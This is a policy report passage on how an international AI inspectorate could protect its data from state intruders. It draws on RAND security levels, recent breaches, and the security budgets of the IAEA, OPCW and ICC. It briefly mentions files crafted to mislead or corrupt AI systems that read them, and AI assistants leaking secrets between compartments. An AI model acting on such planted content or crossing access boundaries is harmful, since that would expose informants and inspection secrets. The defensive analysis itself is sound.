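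The agency may have had a chance to prevent the breach. An anonymous whistleblower told The New Humanitarian that an independent expert had reported weaknesses in the application two days beforehand. The warning came through a channel meant for feedback from aid recipients. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked*, a protest letter from a digital rights group and other signatories, cites more details from the same news organization. Staff reportedly passed the warning to headquarters and were told the problem had been solved, but the breach happened the day they passed it on and went unnoticed for another one to two days.

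This account depends heavily on one anonymous source, and the letter repeats it without confirming it independently. When Antoniuk wrote *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients*, the agency had not explained how the intruders got in, so outsiders could not tell whether the intruders had used the weakness the expert described. If the account is correct, the agency received good information in time but failed to act on it properly, which is a different failure from not sharing information.

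The agency told aid recipients about the breach in a Telegram message on 31 May, 17 days after it happened. It did not publish the number of households affected, but disclosed it in a reply to The New Humanitarian. On 2 June it announced that it had suspended the application. A spokesperson said it had taken "immediate action to shut down the platform", which is consistent with the June announcement only if the shutdown came before the announcement or the agency was measuring "immediate" from some point after the breach.

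The World Food Programme was much quicker than the UN offices in Geneva and Vienna to tell the people affected. But those people also faced a more immediate danger, because the data could help someone find a particular family in a war zone. Access Now and the other signatories called for an independent investigation and for the application to stay offline until a full risk assessment was complete.

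No one had claimed responsibility by early June, and the agency had not publicly identified a suspect. It said it was unaware of any "misuse or exploitation" of the data. This is weak reassurance, because a criminal might wait months before using stolen phone numbers for fraud, and an intelligence service could use the locations without revealing their source.

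## What it takes to resist the most capable state intruders

The attackers who broke into the UN's servers in 2019 used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Prompt updates would not stop a top-tier state intruder, who can also exploit flaws that nobody else knows about, bribe employees and alter equipment before delivery.

### Grading attackers and defences

Much of the work on this problem grades attackers on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for which the US research organization RAND interviewed about 30 experts. The report covers the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that encode an AI system's abilities, but its grades, called operational capacities (OC), would fit attackers on almost any target.

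| Grade | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attacker |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker |
| OC3 | 10 | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored group or intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | A leading state pursuing a top priority |

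Attackers at the top two grades, OC4 and OC5, can also use a state's existing infrastructure, legal cover and intercepted communications. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an AI inspectorate should expect to face them. OC5 operations are much rarer, and a state would need an unusually strong reason to mount one. A single OC5 operation could have more than twice the budget that the IAEA's members approved for the whole agency in 2023.

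RAND also asked its experts how likely each kind of attack was to succeed. The table gives their rough average for six of the 38 kinds.

| Attack | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bribing an insider | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Compromising purchased services or equipment | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
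| Reaching an isolated network | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Reading signals that equipment leaks | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

An attack counts as a "success" in these figures if it brings the intruder closer to the target, so they do not give the chance of a complete theft. They assume a technology company with basic defences, except where the attack is aimed at a particular defence, such as an isolated network. The experts disagreed most about OC4 and OC5, where much of the evidence is secret.

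### The highest security level

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match the five grades of attacker (OC1 to OC5). An SL4 system can "likely" stop most OC4 operations. RAND was more cautious about SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Even an organization that met every SL5 requirement would have no guarantee of stopping them.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL5 adds a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, and protection equivalent to that given to the most sensitive US intelligence. It also requires eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

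Layers of defence need to be independent as well as numerous. If each of eight layers had a 50 per cent chance of stopping an intruder, only 0.4 per cent of intruders would get through them all. But if one administrator could switch off four of the layers, an intruder who recruited that administrator would have to get through only the other four, and would have about a 6 per cent chance of success.

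RAND (2024) concluded that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the measures could take years. Its experts disagreed widely about the top grades. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND's later report *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about narrow uses. It concludes that builders could already use proven technology to make SL5 sites that only run finished AI models, with fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommended starting detailed design and prototypes, so its conclusion rests on a design rather than a site that has withstood attacks.

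*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the SL5 requirements that take longest to prepare for. The non-profit task force it was written for wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the only broad cost estimate, tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres for US AI. This is a poor guide to an inspectorate's costs, because an inspectorate could do much of its work without a large AI data centre. Nevo also co-wrote the 2024 RAND study, so his essay is not an independent check on it.

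Costs also rise steeply towards the top of the scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that each additional layer of protection is much more expensive. A new inspectorate would at least avoid the cost of converting old systems. Building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

### Isolated networks and controlled exits

An SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. In the draft standard, the most valuable systems sit within this network in a separate enclave that runs only tested and approved code. Sites in different cities can connect through encryption devices from two suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues were unsure whether even this would protect long-distance links between enclaves from a capable state. If not, an inspectorate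 might have to send encrypted drives between its offices by courier.

Isolation requires a second set of computers and people to maintain them, but the lost time may be a bigger burden, because staff cannot search the web or email an outside colleague from the isolated network. At SL5, nobody may connect an outside device to it, even to fix an urgent breakdown. Full isolation is probably rare in UN organizations, since many share data centres or servers and much of their software now depends on remote access.

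An isolated network still needs some way to release information. One defence for AI companies is to physically limit how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 93 days to copy, which gives defenders time to notice. A one-megabyte inspection report would take eight seconds. An inspectorate's most valuable secrets might fit on one page, so speed limits would do little to protect them.

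*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers a closer match, research ideas that an employee could give away in a short conversation. Its main answer is compartmentalization, or dividing secrets so that each person can reach only a few. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and at level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive ones.

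This would be awkward for an inspectorate, because analysts may need to compare records from several sites to discover a violation. The inspectorate could let a very small group see combined results while everyone else worked on one country or company. People would also have to review each document before it left the network, which could delay urgent findings. UN organizations were far from this standard in 2021, when some departments used free file-sharing accounts.

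### Suppliers and incoming files

A state may find it easier to tamper with equipment being shipped to an organization than to break into the organization's network. At SL4, specialists have to audit the code built into hardware. At SL5, software and hardware must come from the organization itself or an extremely reliable source. Thiergart and colleagues also called for lists of approved suppliers, physical inspections and tests for counterfeit parts.

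These checks reduce the number of bidders and delay purchases. For level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommended separate supply channels for different compartments, so that one compromised supplier could not affect them all. This would mean losing bulk discounts and employing more purchasing staff. UN organizations have procurement rules, but years of uncoordinated purchases and ageing software suggest that few could trace every component in their systems.

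An inspectorate would also have to accept files from the states and companies it inspected, and any of those files might contain an attack. The draft standard would keep incoming files in a separate area until both software and people had checked them. It acknowledges that reliably detecting malicious content designed to mislead or corrupt AI systems is an unsolved research problem. An inspectorate that used AI to read companies' records would need to plan for this, perhaps by having analysts check important conclusions against the original documents.

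### Vetted staff and two-person rules

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered spies, bribery and careless conversation the most serious threats. Technical controls offer limited protection against someone who is allowed to know a secret and chooses to repeat it.

The draft standard has five levels of vetting. The highest includes interviews with employees and their references. Only people vetted at that level may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they may not work there alone. Two people must approve each critical operation, so an intruder would have to recruit or deceive both.

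The two-person rule is expensive for work that continues day and night. If each employee works 1,700 hours a year, keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, and keeping two takes about 10. The rule also inevitably causes some delays, because one absence can stop the work. An inspectorate could limit the cost by applying the rule only to actions such as changing a record or copying a secret file.

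Other level 5 restrictions would be harder to reconcile with inspections. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and even living quarters on site, but inspectors have to travel, often to the countries most interested in their work. Inspectors could be limited to carrying the information needed for one visit, with stricter rules for the people who manage the central records.

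Thiergart and colleagues left open whether private vetting could ever be sufficient without government help. Such help would create a problem for an international body, which might have to let a member state decide whom the body could trust. Most UN organizations depend heavily on contractors and are unlikely to have vetting and two-person rules of this kind.

### Protected rooms

Computers and cables give off faint signals that sensitive equipment can sometimes read from outside a room. Listening devices can also pick up conversations without access to the network. The draft standard therefore adapts US rules for rooms where staff handle intelligence secrets, with shielded walls, controlled power supplies and entrances that admit people one at a time. At Level 4, the protections for research ideas also include soundproof rooms and a ban on outside devices.

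Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed about these measures. Several with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the most advanced ones were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts had more relevant experience, but may also have been used to larger budgets.

A protected room requires construction and periodic inspection, and a level 5 facility can take years to build and approve. Working in one is also slower, since people must leave their phones outside and cannot take the work home. Most UN organizations probably do not have such rooms for everyday work, and many share buildings. An inspectorate would need enough protected space for its analysts and for meetings about inspection results, because shielding only the server room would not protect what people said elsewhere.

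### Constant monitoring

At SL3 and above, people and software continuously check sensitive activity for anything unusual. SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs of that activity, so an intruder who gains control of a computer cannot simply erase them. That protection could have helped the UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, where intruders erased the logs in 2019.

Monitoring is also the requirement UN organizations most often meet in some form, with their own tools or through UNICC. However, standard office monitoring mainly detects known threats. An isolated network would probably need its own analysts, because sending its records to an outside provider would create another way for data to leave.

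Monitoring for insider threats also examines how employees use files, whom they know and sometimes where they travel. This may discourage people from reporting their own mistakes or from joining the inspectorate.

### Independent attack tests

An organization can have all these defences and still configure one badly. For SL4, RAND recommended attack tests by people with experience of intelligence agencies, including attempts to enter buildings. At SL5, the organization also searches for flaws nobody has reported.

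Nevo proposed quarterly tests of important US AI systems, led by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA. The testers would sometimes start with an employee's access to see whether the defences could stop a disloyal insider. He argued that commercial testers could not reproduce the most advanced state methods.

Some UN organizations already pay for penetration tests, but these are usually much narrower than an attack by a capable state. More realistic tests require highly paid specialists, as well as staff time to fix the weaknesses they find. An inspectorate would also have to decide whom it could trust to learn its weaknesses, since testers from a national agency could share them with their own government.

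### Why ISO 27001 is not enough

An organization chooses for itself which risks to address, so it could hold an ISO 27001 certificate without ever considering an OC5 operation. Certification does not require the auditor to spend months trying to break in, recruit an employee or intercept new equipment.

Stricter standards have gaps too. Thiergart and colleagues started from the US government's detailed catalogue of security controls and still had to add requirements for SL5. According to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards for unclassified data centres rarely require enough protection against leaked signals. RAND stressed that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. An average score across many controls can therefore hide a single weakness that would let an intruder in.

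Certification is still useful for an inspectorate's ordinary systems. For its most sensitive systems, governing bodies should ask how capable an attacker the defences are meant to stop, and who has tried to defeat them.

### How AI changes the attacker's costs

RAND grades operations by their people, time and money, and AI can reduce how much of each an attack requires. If AI did nine tenths of the work in an OC4 operation, 10 people could do the work of 100. A criminal syndicate could then supply that labour, but it would still lack a state's agents, legal cover and access to communications networks. AI should therefore narrow the gap between criminals and states more for digital attacks than for bribery or break-ins.

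In 2024, RAND marked seven kinds of attack as likely to change quickly, including deceiving employees and cracking passwords. It expected AI to improve personalized phishing early, because language models were already automating it. RAND's estimates of weaker attackers' chances of success are therefore probably too low now, at least for these methods.

AI could also help attackers find unknown software flaws. RAND reported market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million per flaw, which limits how many most groups can afford. It warned that defending against an attacker with 50 flaws is very different from defending against one with two, because 50 flaws can defeat several layers of software protection. If AI makes flaws much cheaper to find, isolation and limits built into hardware will become more important.

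Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. But Nevo expected attackers to benefit sooner, because defenders often need evaluations and approvals before they can change an important system. This is especially dangerous for organizations like the UN bodies that searched for flaws once a year or less.

An inspectorate's own AI tools would need controls as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that an assistant with access to many files could reveal secrets from one compartment to someone in another. Their level 4 rules therefore allow AI coding assistants only if they run locally. An inspectorate should give each assistant no more access than the employee using it has.

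### Can money buy enough protection?

The argument that an inspectorate can resist the most capable state intruders depends on keeping the protected system small. RAND's 2026 proposal is plausible largely because its data centres would do one job with fixed software. An inspectorate could isolate its inspection records, encryption keys and the identities of confidential sources, and leave payroll and travel on an ordinary network. It would then need the most expensive protection for perhaps a few rooms and a few dozen people. Some of RAND's experts thought that AI model weights could be secure only if access was limited to a similarly small group.

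Other experts thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND listed US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme among well-defended targets that had suffered severe breaches. Small secrets are also easy to remember and repeat, and an inspectorate has to share some of them to do its job.

The chance of at least one breach also grows over time. In a hypothetical example, an inspectorate faces two serious operations a year and has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one. Its chance of stopping all 20 over a decade is only about 36 per cent. Raising the chance of stopping each operation to 99 per cent would raise the ten-year figure to about 82 per cent. An inspectorate should therefore pay for strong protection and still expect that it may fail.

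### The Cloud One breach

Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform, was reportedly breached despite a large security budget. Reuters published the story on 27 November 2026, citing unnamed sources, according to IBTimes UK's *US Air Force Cloud One Reportedly Breached* (2026). The platform supports payroll, maintenance and logistics, and some applications for air defence and munitions management.

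Staff found an intrusion into a US Air Force cloud computing platform while trying to upgrade it in October, according to TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack* (2026). The intruders had reportedly used a software flaw to reach a layer that controls other parts of the system. Reuters could not establish how far they had gone or whether they had taken anything, and the Air Force declined to discuss the security of specific systems. TechRadar called the intruders "cybercriminals", but nobody had publicly identified them, so the case is not evidence of what either criminals or states can do.

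Cloud One is also a large platform that uses several commercial cloud providers, so its breach is weak evidence about a small isolated network. The reported disruption is more useful to an inspectorate because it suggests that cleaning up after one intrusion may leave a system more exposed to another. Work to move other applications to the platform stopped, some users lost administrator access, and staff could not install updates while new flaws were becoming public.

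### Planning for a breach

An inspectorate can limit this disruption by keeping clean spare equipment and practising inspections without its main network. It also needs to decide in advance who can shut down a system and which work must continue.

Splitting files among separate databases can limit how much one breach reveals, though it does not necessarily reduce the average loss. If an inspectorate stores 50 files, one for each site, in a single database with a 5 per cent yearly risk of a breach, it loses an average of 2.5 files a year. Dividing them equally among five databases, each with the same independent risk, leaves that average unchanged. The chance of at least one breach rises to about 23 per cent, but the chance of losing all 50 files in a year falls almost to zero. This is probably better for an inspectorate, which might survive the exposure of 10 sites but not of every site it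 had visited. Deleting files it no longer needs would reduce the average loss.

The inspectorate needs different plans for stolen secrets and altered records. It cannot undo the theft of a secret, so it should collect no more than it needs and quickly warn the affected company or source. It can often correct an altered record if it has kept the original measurement in write-once storage controlled by a separate team. If the original is also in doubt, inspectors may need the right to return to the site and measure again.

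## What comparable international bodies spend on security

Four international bodies resemble an AI inspectorate more closely than most UN organizations do, because states have strong reasons to steal their secrets or tamper with their findings. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and investigates suspected chemical attacks. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. The International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutes people for war crimes and other atrocities, and holds the identities of protected witnesses.

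### The published figures

The table uses 2026 figures, except for the ICC. The IAEA's figures come from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), and the OPCW's come from its member states' budget decision (OPCW, 2025). The ICC's figure is the amount the court requested, taken from the summary *Projet de budget-programme de la Cour pénale internationale pour 2025* (2024).

| Body and budget line | Year | Amount | What it includes |
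|---|---|---:|---|
| IAEA, regular budget | 2026 | €442.1 million | All work paid for mainly by assessed contributions |
| IAEA, ICT for safeguards (inspections) | 2026 | €18.2 million | Software, networks, user support and the security line below |
| IAEA, security for safeguards | 2026 | €2.1 million | Procedures, incident response, recovery plans and staff training |
| IAEA, central ICT | 2026 | €11.5 million | Computing for the whole agency, with security not shown separately |
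| IAEA, ICT and information security investment | 2026 | €1.7 million | Replacement of networks, data centre equipment and software |
| OPCW, total budget | 2026 | €82.9 million | Inspections, administration and payments into two special funds |
| OPCW, payment into its security fund | 2026 | €1.8 million | Cybersecurity, business continuity and physical security |
| ICC, total budget | 2025, requested | €202.6 million | The whole Court |

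The CTBTO's members adopted a budget with zero nominal growth for 2026–27 (CTBTO, 2026), so its total stays the same even if prices rise. The CTBTO has less information to keep confidential than the other three bodies because it shares its sensor data with its member states. Its main security task is to prevent anyone from altering the data or interrupting their delivery.

The 2027 figures are provisional. IAEA members were discussing a 2027 budget update in May 2026, when the EU (2026) commented on a draft. The OPCW's Executive Council took up a draft 2027 budget in October, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

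The security amounts in the table are lower bounds. Some security staff and software appear under other headings, and donors may pay for projects outside the regular budget. A government may also lend experts, donate equipment or test a network without either side disclosing it. For these four bodies, such help could be worth more than the published amounts.

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 probably provides between €2.1 million and about €31 million for digital security. The lower figure is its only separate line for security, which is for safeguards. The upper figure assumes that all the money in the safeguards, central and investment lines for ICT goes to security. The actual amount is probably nearer the lower figure, since most ICT money pays for ordinary computing.

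Even the lower figure compares well with the 2018 estimate for the UN. The IAEA's safeguards and central ICT budgets together make up 6.7 per cent of its regular budget, and the security line alone is about 7 per cent of those ICT budgets. The IAEA therefore roughly meets the 7 per cent industry benchmark, whichever figure is used.

That is a low standard for an organization with the IAEA's adversaries. An intelligence agency could spend nearly five times the safeguards security budget line on a single OC4 operation. If the whole line went to salaries, it would pay for about 14 people at the average cost of a post in the UN Secretariat's ICT office. Keeping two people on duty day and night would take 10 of them, leaving four for all other work.

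### How the IAEA protects safeguards data

Safeguards data include states' declarations of their nuclear material, inspection results, laboratory analyses and plans for future checks. An intruder might learn from the plans which sites inspectors mean to visit, or hide missing material by altering a declaration or a measurement.

Some of the protection comes from law and costs little. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, published in 1972, requires the agency to ask for no more information than it needs. Within the agency, confidential information may go only to people who need it for their safeguards duties. A state may also ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of sending a copy to Vienna.

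The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access, requires the IAEA to have a strict system for handling confidential information. The system must include conditions in staff contracts and procedures for suspected breaches. The IAEA's Board of Governors approves the system and reviews it periodically.

An AI inspectorate could copy the rule on sensitive designs. A company might let inspectors read its training records in a room at its own data centre, so a breach at the inspectorate would expose less. The company could later replace the records, but inspectors could detect this by taking a checksum with them, which would not reveal the contents.

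The IAEA also trains safeguards staff to classify sensitive information and handle it accordingly. Access rules depend on the classification, so if an analyst labels a secret report as routine, hundreds of people may be able to open it.

The safeguards department runs its own email, file storage, databases, network and help desk, so the agency's other systems can be more open. The system for managing the agency's development projects, for example, runs on a commercial cloud platform and has more than 3,000 users, most of them in member states. A single network for both purposes would leave much less separation between those users and the inspection records.

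A separate operation makes a network easier to isolate but does not prove that the IAEA has isolated it. The budget does not describe the connections between the two operations, and publishing them would help an attacker. Safeguards systems also need some outside connections, because instruments at nuclear sites send data to the agency remotely, regional offices use the department's systems, and states report through software that the department maintains. The IAEA plans to use more remote transmission so that checks can continue when inspectors cannot travel, so it will have more incoming data to inspect for tampering.

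The duplication is expensive. Infrastructure and user support for safeguards cost €8.1 million in 2026, compared with €11.5 million for all central ICT. Developing specialized software costs another €8 million, though the agency would have to spend most of that even with a single network.

The IAEA measures the department's security partly by the maturity of its critical controls and partly by the share of disaster recovery tests that succeed. Recovery tests show whether people can restore a system, not just whether they have a plan. But neither measure shows how capable an attacker the defences could stop.

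### What the IAEA cannot afford

The IAEA's regular budget covers some of its activities, and it seeks voluntary contributions for the others, which it calls "unfunded". The table compares what the agency needs with what the regular budget provides, in millions of euros.

| Item | Period | Needed | Provided | Share provided |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Security for safeguards | 2026 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 78% |
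| Safeguards ICT infrastructure and support | 2026 | 13.3 | 8.1 | 61% |
| ICT and information security investment | 2026–27 | 20.0 | 3.4 | 17% |
| Replacement of safeguards equipment and software | 2026–27 | 13.8 | 0 | 0% |
| Physical security upgrades at the Vienna headquarters | 2026–27 | 2.8 | 0 | 0% |

The IAEA's day-to-day security team is fairly well funded, but most investment depends on donors. Donors may still fill some of the gaps, so the table does not show what the agency will finally spend. The agency may also have overestimated its needs. The fourth row is only partly about security, because it covers items from data centres to radiation detectors, and the most urgent purchases are measuring instruments.

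The investment money comes from the Major Capital Investment Fund, which the IAEA created in 2009 to spread the cost of large projects over several years. Members pay a fixed amount into it through the regular budget, and the agency can add unspent money from earlier years. Under the fund's ten-year plan, ICT and information security need €96.7 million between 2026 and 2035, or almost €10 million a year. The regular budget provided €3.4 million for this purpose in 2025 and provides about half as much in 2026.

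This money would replace ageing networks and data centre equipment and improve disaster backup systems. It would also move data exchanges between the agency's systems onto a common platform, partly to stop sensitive data from spreading around the agency. Delays could therefore leave copies of that data in places where they are harder to protect.

The IAEA proposed a budget that would rise only with prices, as it had in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2024–2025*. Members instead agreed to keep the 2026–27 budget at its 2025 level in euros, €51 million less than proposed over the two years. If prices rise by 3.8 per cent a year, as the agency estimated, the €18.2 million for safeguards ICT will buy about 7 per cent less in 2027 than in 2025. Members have not asked for a matching reduction in inspections, and the department still aims for "the highest standards of information security".

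The agency also has little cash for an emergency. Its working capital fund holds €15.2 million, enough for less than two weeks of regular spending. If a serious cyberattack came in a month when several large contributors had not paid, the agency could have to choose between rebuilding a network and sending out inspectors.

### The OPCW's security fund

The OPCW's members created a special fund for cybersecurity, physical security and business continuity (keeping essential work going during a crisis) in November 2018, seven months after Dutch authorities caught Russian officers trying to break into the organization's wireless network. The fund can carry money over from one budget period to the next.

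Seven years later, in November 2025, members extended the fund for another 24 months and added €1.75 million. The fund already held €4.1 million, but the OPCW had committed or was about to commit all of it. Some of the new money will help finish improvements to the headquarters building, which demonstrators forced their way into in December 2021.

The new payment equals 2.1 per cent of the OPCW's 2026 budget, a larger share than the IAEA's security line. However, it is a one-off, and the provisional 2027 budget includes no payment into the fund. Spread over two years, the payment comes to about €880,000 a year, or roughly 1 per cent of the budget, and it covers three kinds of security. The OPCW's regular budget may also pay for security staff and software, but the OPCW decision does not show these costs separately.

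The €1.75 million is about half of the OPCW's cash surplus for 2023. Such surpluses have historically arisen mostly because members paid their dues too late for the OPCW to spend the money that year. The security fund therefore tends to have more to draw on when members have paid late. If everyone paid on time, it would lose its latest source of income, though members could still vote money for it directly.

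The method is also slow because auditors have to confirm the surplus and members have to agree how to use it. Money from 2023 reached the fund only through the 2026 budget. The members called their decision exceptional, so the OPCW cannot safely rely on this funding to hire permanent analysts.

Donors have also helped. The EU (2021) decided to continue supporting the OPCW's cybersecurity programme, partly to modernize the organization's ICT infrastructure. The 2026 budget's sources of income do not include such project grants, so the table would not show any similar help today.

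In the 2025 decision, members encouraged the OPCW to bring its core activities gradually into the regular budget, as far as practicable, but they again relied on a surplus for the security fund.

### Two intrusions at the ICC

The ICC announced on 19 September 2023 that it had detected unusual activity in its information systems the week before. A month later, it described the intrusion as a targeted and sophisticated attack aimed at espionage. It could not confirm who was responsible, and Dutch authorities were investigating. The Court promised to contact people directly if it found that data entrusted to it had been compromised. It also planned to strengthen its defences, in part by moving to cloud computing faster. Cloud computing can improve security, but it makes a court under US sanctions more dependent on its suppliers.

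On 30 June 2025, the ICC announced that it had discovered another sophisticated, targeted intrusion late the previous week. It said its alert and response systems had worked quickly and it had contained the incident, but it was still assessing the effects.

The Court disclosed both intrusions within days, and was much more open than the UN offices in Geneva and Vienna had been in 2019. However, it did not say in its announcements how the intruders got in, how long they had access or what they took.

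After the 2023 attack, the Court requested €19.1 million more for 2025 than its approved budget for 2024, an increase of 10.4 per cent. The increase was for the whole Court, including investigations and trials, and the total does not separate out security, so it is poor evidence of how much the Court wanted to spend on security. It is no evidence of what the Court bought, because the Assembly of States Parties, the Court's governing body, could reduce the request.

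The Court published the summary of its 2025 budget request in July 2024, and the Assembly met to consider it that December. Money from that budget would have become available in January 2025, more than 15 months after the first attack. The Court may have found some money sooner by changing its 2024 plans or using reserves. But if it relied on the normal budget cycle, it had less than six months to hire people and install equipment before the second intrusion.

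The second attack also came at a bad time for the 2026 budget. The summary of the *Proposed Programme Budget for 2026 of the International Criminal Court* (2025) is dated 14 July 2025, two weeks after the Court announced the intrusion. The Court could hardly have finished investigating by then, let alone worked out the cost of a full response. Unless it revised the request later in the year, that cost would have had to wait for the 2027 budget.

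The second intrusion shows that whatever the Court did after 2023 was not enough to keep every capable attacker out, but it does not show that the Court wasted its money. Suppose the improvements, if they worked, cut the chance of a serious intrusion from 50 to 25 per cent a year. The chance of at least one more in the 21 months between the two discoveries would then be about 40 per cent if they worked and 70 per cent if they failed. Someone who at first thought these two outcomes equally likely should make only a modest change, lowering the chance that the improvements worked from 50 to about 36 per cent.

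The Court also credited its alert system with the quick discovery, which may be a sign of progress. If intruders were inside for months in 2023 but only for days in 2025, the Court was much better protected the second time, even though both count as breaches. Outsiders cannot check this unless the Court publishes how long the intruders had access each time, and the Court has an interest in describing its response as swift.

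### When the money comes

The OPCW created its security fund after an attack. The ICC's larger budget request also came after an attack, though not necessarily because of attackers. UN governing bodies had likewise tended to take an interest in cybersecurity after a major attack.

The IAEA is a partial exception. Its security team for safeguards has a permanent line in the regular budget, which the agency justifies by growing threats and its duty to protect states' information rather than by any one incident. An inspectorate whose members insist on confidentiality from the start may therefore find it easier to fund security before an incident occurs. Even with this argument, the IAEA lacks regular funding for most of its investment needs.

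Regular budgets tend to pay for ongoing security work, while larger improvements rely more on voluntary contributions or surpluses. At the IAEA, assessed contributions cover most of the security team's work but only a sixth of the planned investment in ICT and information security. The OPCW has used a surplus and help from the EU to improve its security. One-off funding is reasonable for a single large purchase, but security equipment wears out on a fairly predictable schedule, so an organization that treats every replacement as a special project has to find a new donor or surplus every few years.

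The bodies also differ in how far ahead they can commit money. The ICC asks its members for a new budget each year. The OPCW can hold money in its fund for longer but cannot count on the next payment. The IAEA has a detailed ten-year plan but almost none of the funding for it. None of these arrangements gives a security chief a known sum for four or five years, which a long project needs.

This pattern rests on very few cases and may overstate how often funding follows a breach. A special fund created after a public attack is easy to find, but an organization that improved its defences in time may not show that spending in its published budget. The spending of the best-protected bodies could therefore be the hardest to identify.

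## A worked security budget for an AI inspectorate

Existing inspectorates publish too little about their security spending for a new one to base its budget on theirs. A planner can instead list what an AI inspectorate would hold, decide which parts an intruder would most want, and add up the cost of protecting them.

### What the inspectorate would hold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would create a technical body to monitor AI chips, training and research. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the body. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

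States would give this body a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. States would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A developer planning a training run above a set size would have to show the body all its code and data and provide copies of the model on request, including the finished version.

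The body would receive tips from whistleblowers and track where people with experience in restricted research now work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so these files could cover thousands of people. One division would also receive reports of accidental discoveries in forbidden areas of research. Even one page of such a report could describe a shortcut to dangerous AI that the treaty was meant to keep from being found.

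*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes a body that would rely mainly on remote monitoring. It would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and readings that companies volunteer, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. The paper found that, in a database of 33 arms control treaties, permanent inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. An AI inspectorate should therefore expect a constant flow of outside data into its systems.

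The table ranks this information roughly by the damage its loss would do.

| Information | Value to an intruder | Damage if lost or altered |
|---|---|---|
| Model copies, training code and forbidden discoveries | Very high, since they could save years of research | Very high, since nobody can take them back |
| Informants' identities | High for the state or company they accuse | Very high, since informants may face prison or death and others may stop coming forward |
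| Inspection plans and unfinished findings | High until the inspection ends | High, since a violator could hide the evidence |
| Original measurements | High for a violator who can alter them | High, since inspectors could clear a guilty state or accuse an innocent one |
| Register of chips | Moderate | Moderate, and higher for military sites |
| Power-grid, export and cloud data | Low to moderate | Usually low, though altered data could hide a secret site |

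The ranking is a judgement, and the value column depends on the attacker. A state that is cheating might want the informants' names first, while a state trying to catch up in AI would want the code. A major intelligence service would learn little from the register about the largest sites, since Scher and colleagues think such services can probably already locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but it would learn more about small sites. A thief could also use the notices of chip transfers to find out when a valuable shipment would be on the road.

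Some of these secrets would be at risk even without an intrusion. The draft treaty allows the body to disclose an informant's identity only when strictly necessary, but also requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, the second rule would require the body to give Chinese officials the name of a Chinese informant, and better encryption would not prevent that.

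### Cost estimates in the proposals

Published cost estimates for AI oversight bodies do not show what the bodies would spend on their own security. Scher and colleagues would fund their proposed body through assessed contributions from the council's members, and the council would adopt its budget. Their article on training runs requires the body to "maintain robust security practices" but does not specify them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not estimate a total cost either.

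*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviewed the budgets of 20 international bodies and estimated that one enforcing AI standards would cost between $50 million and $500 million a year. Because this range is based on existing organizations, it also reflects any underspending on security among them.

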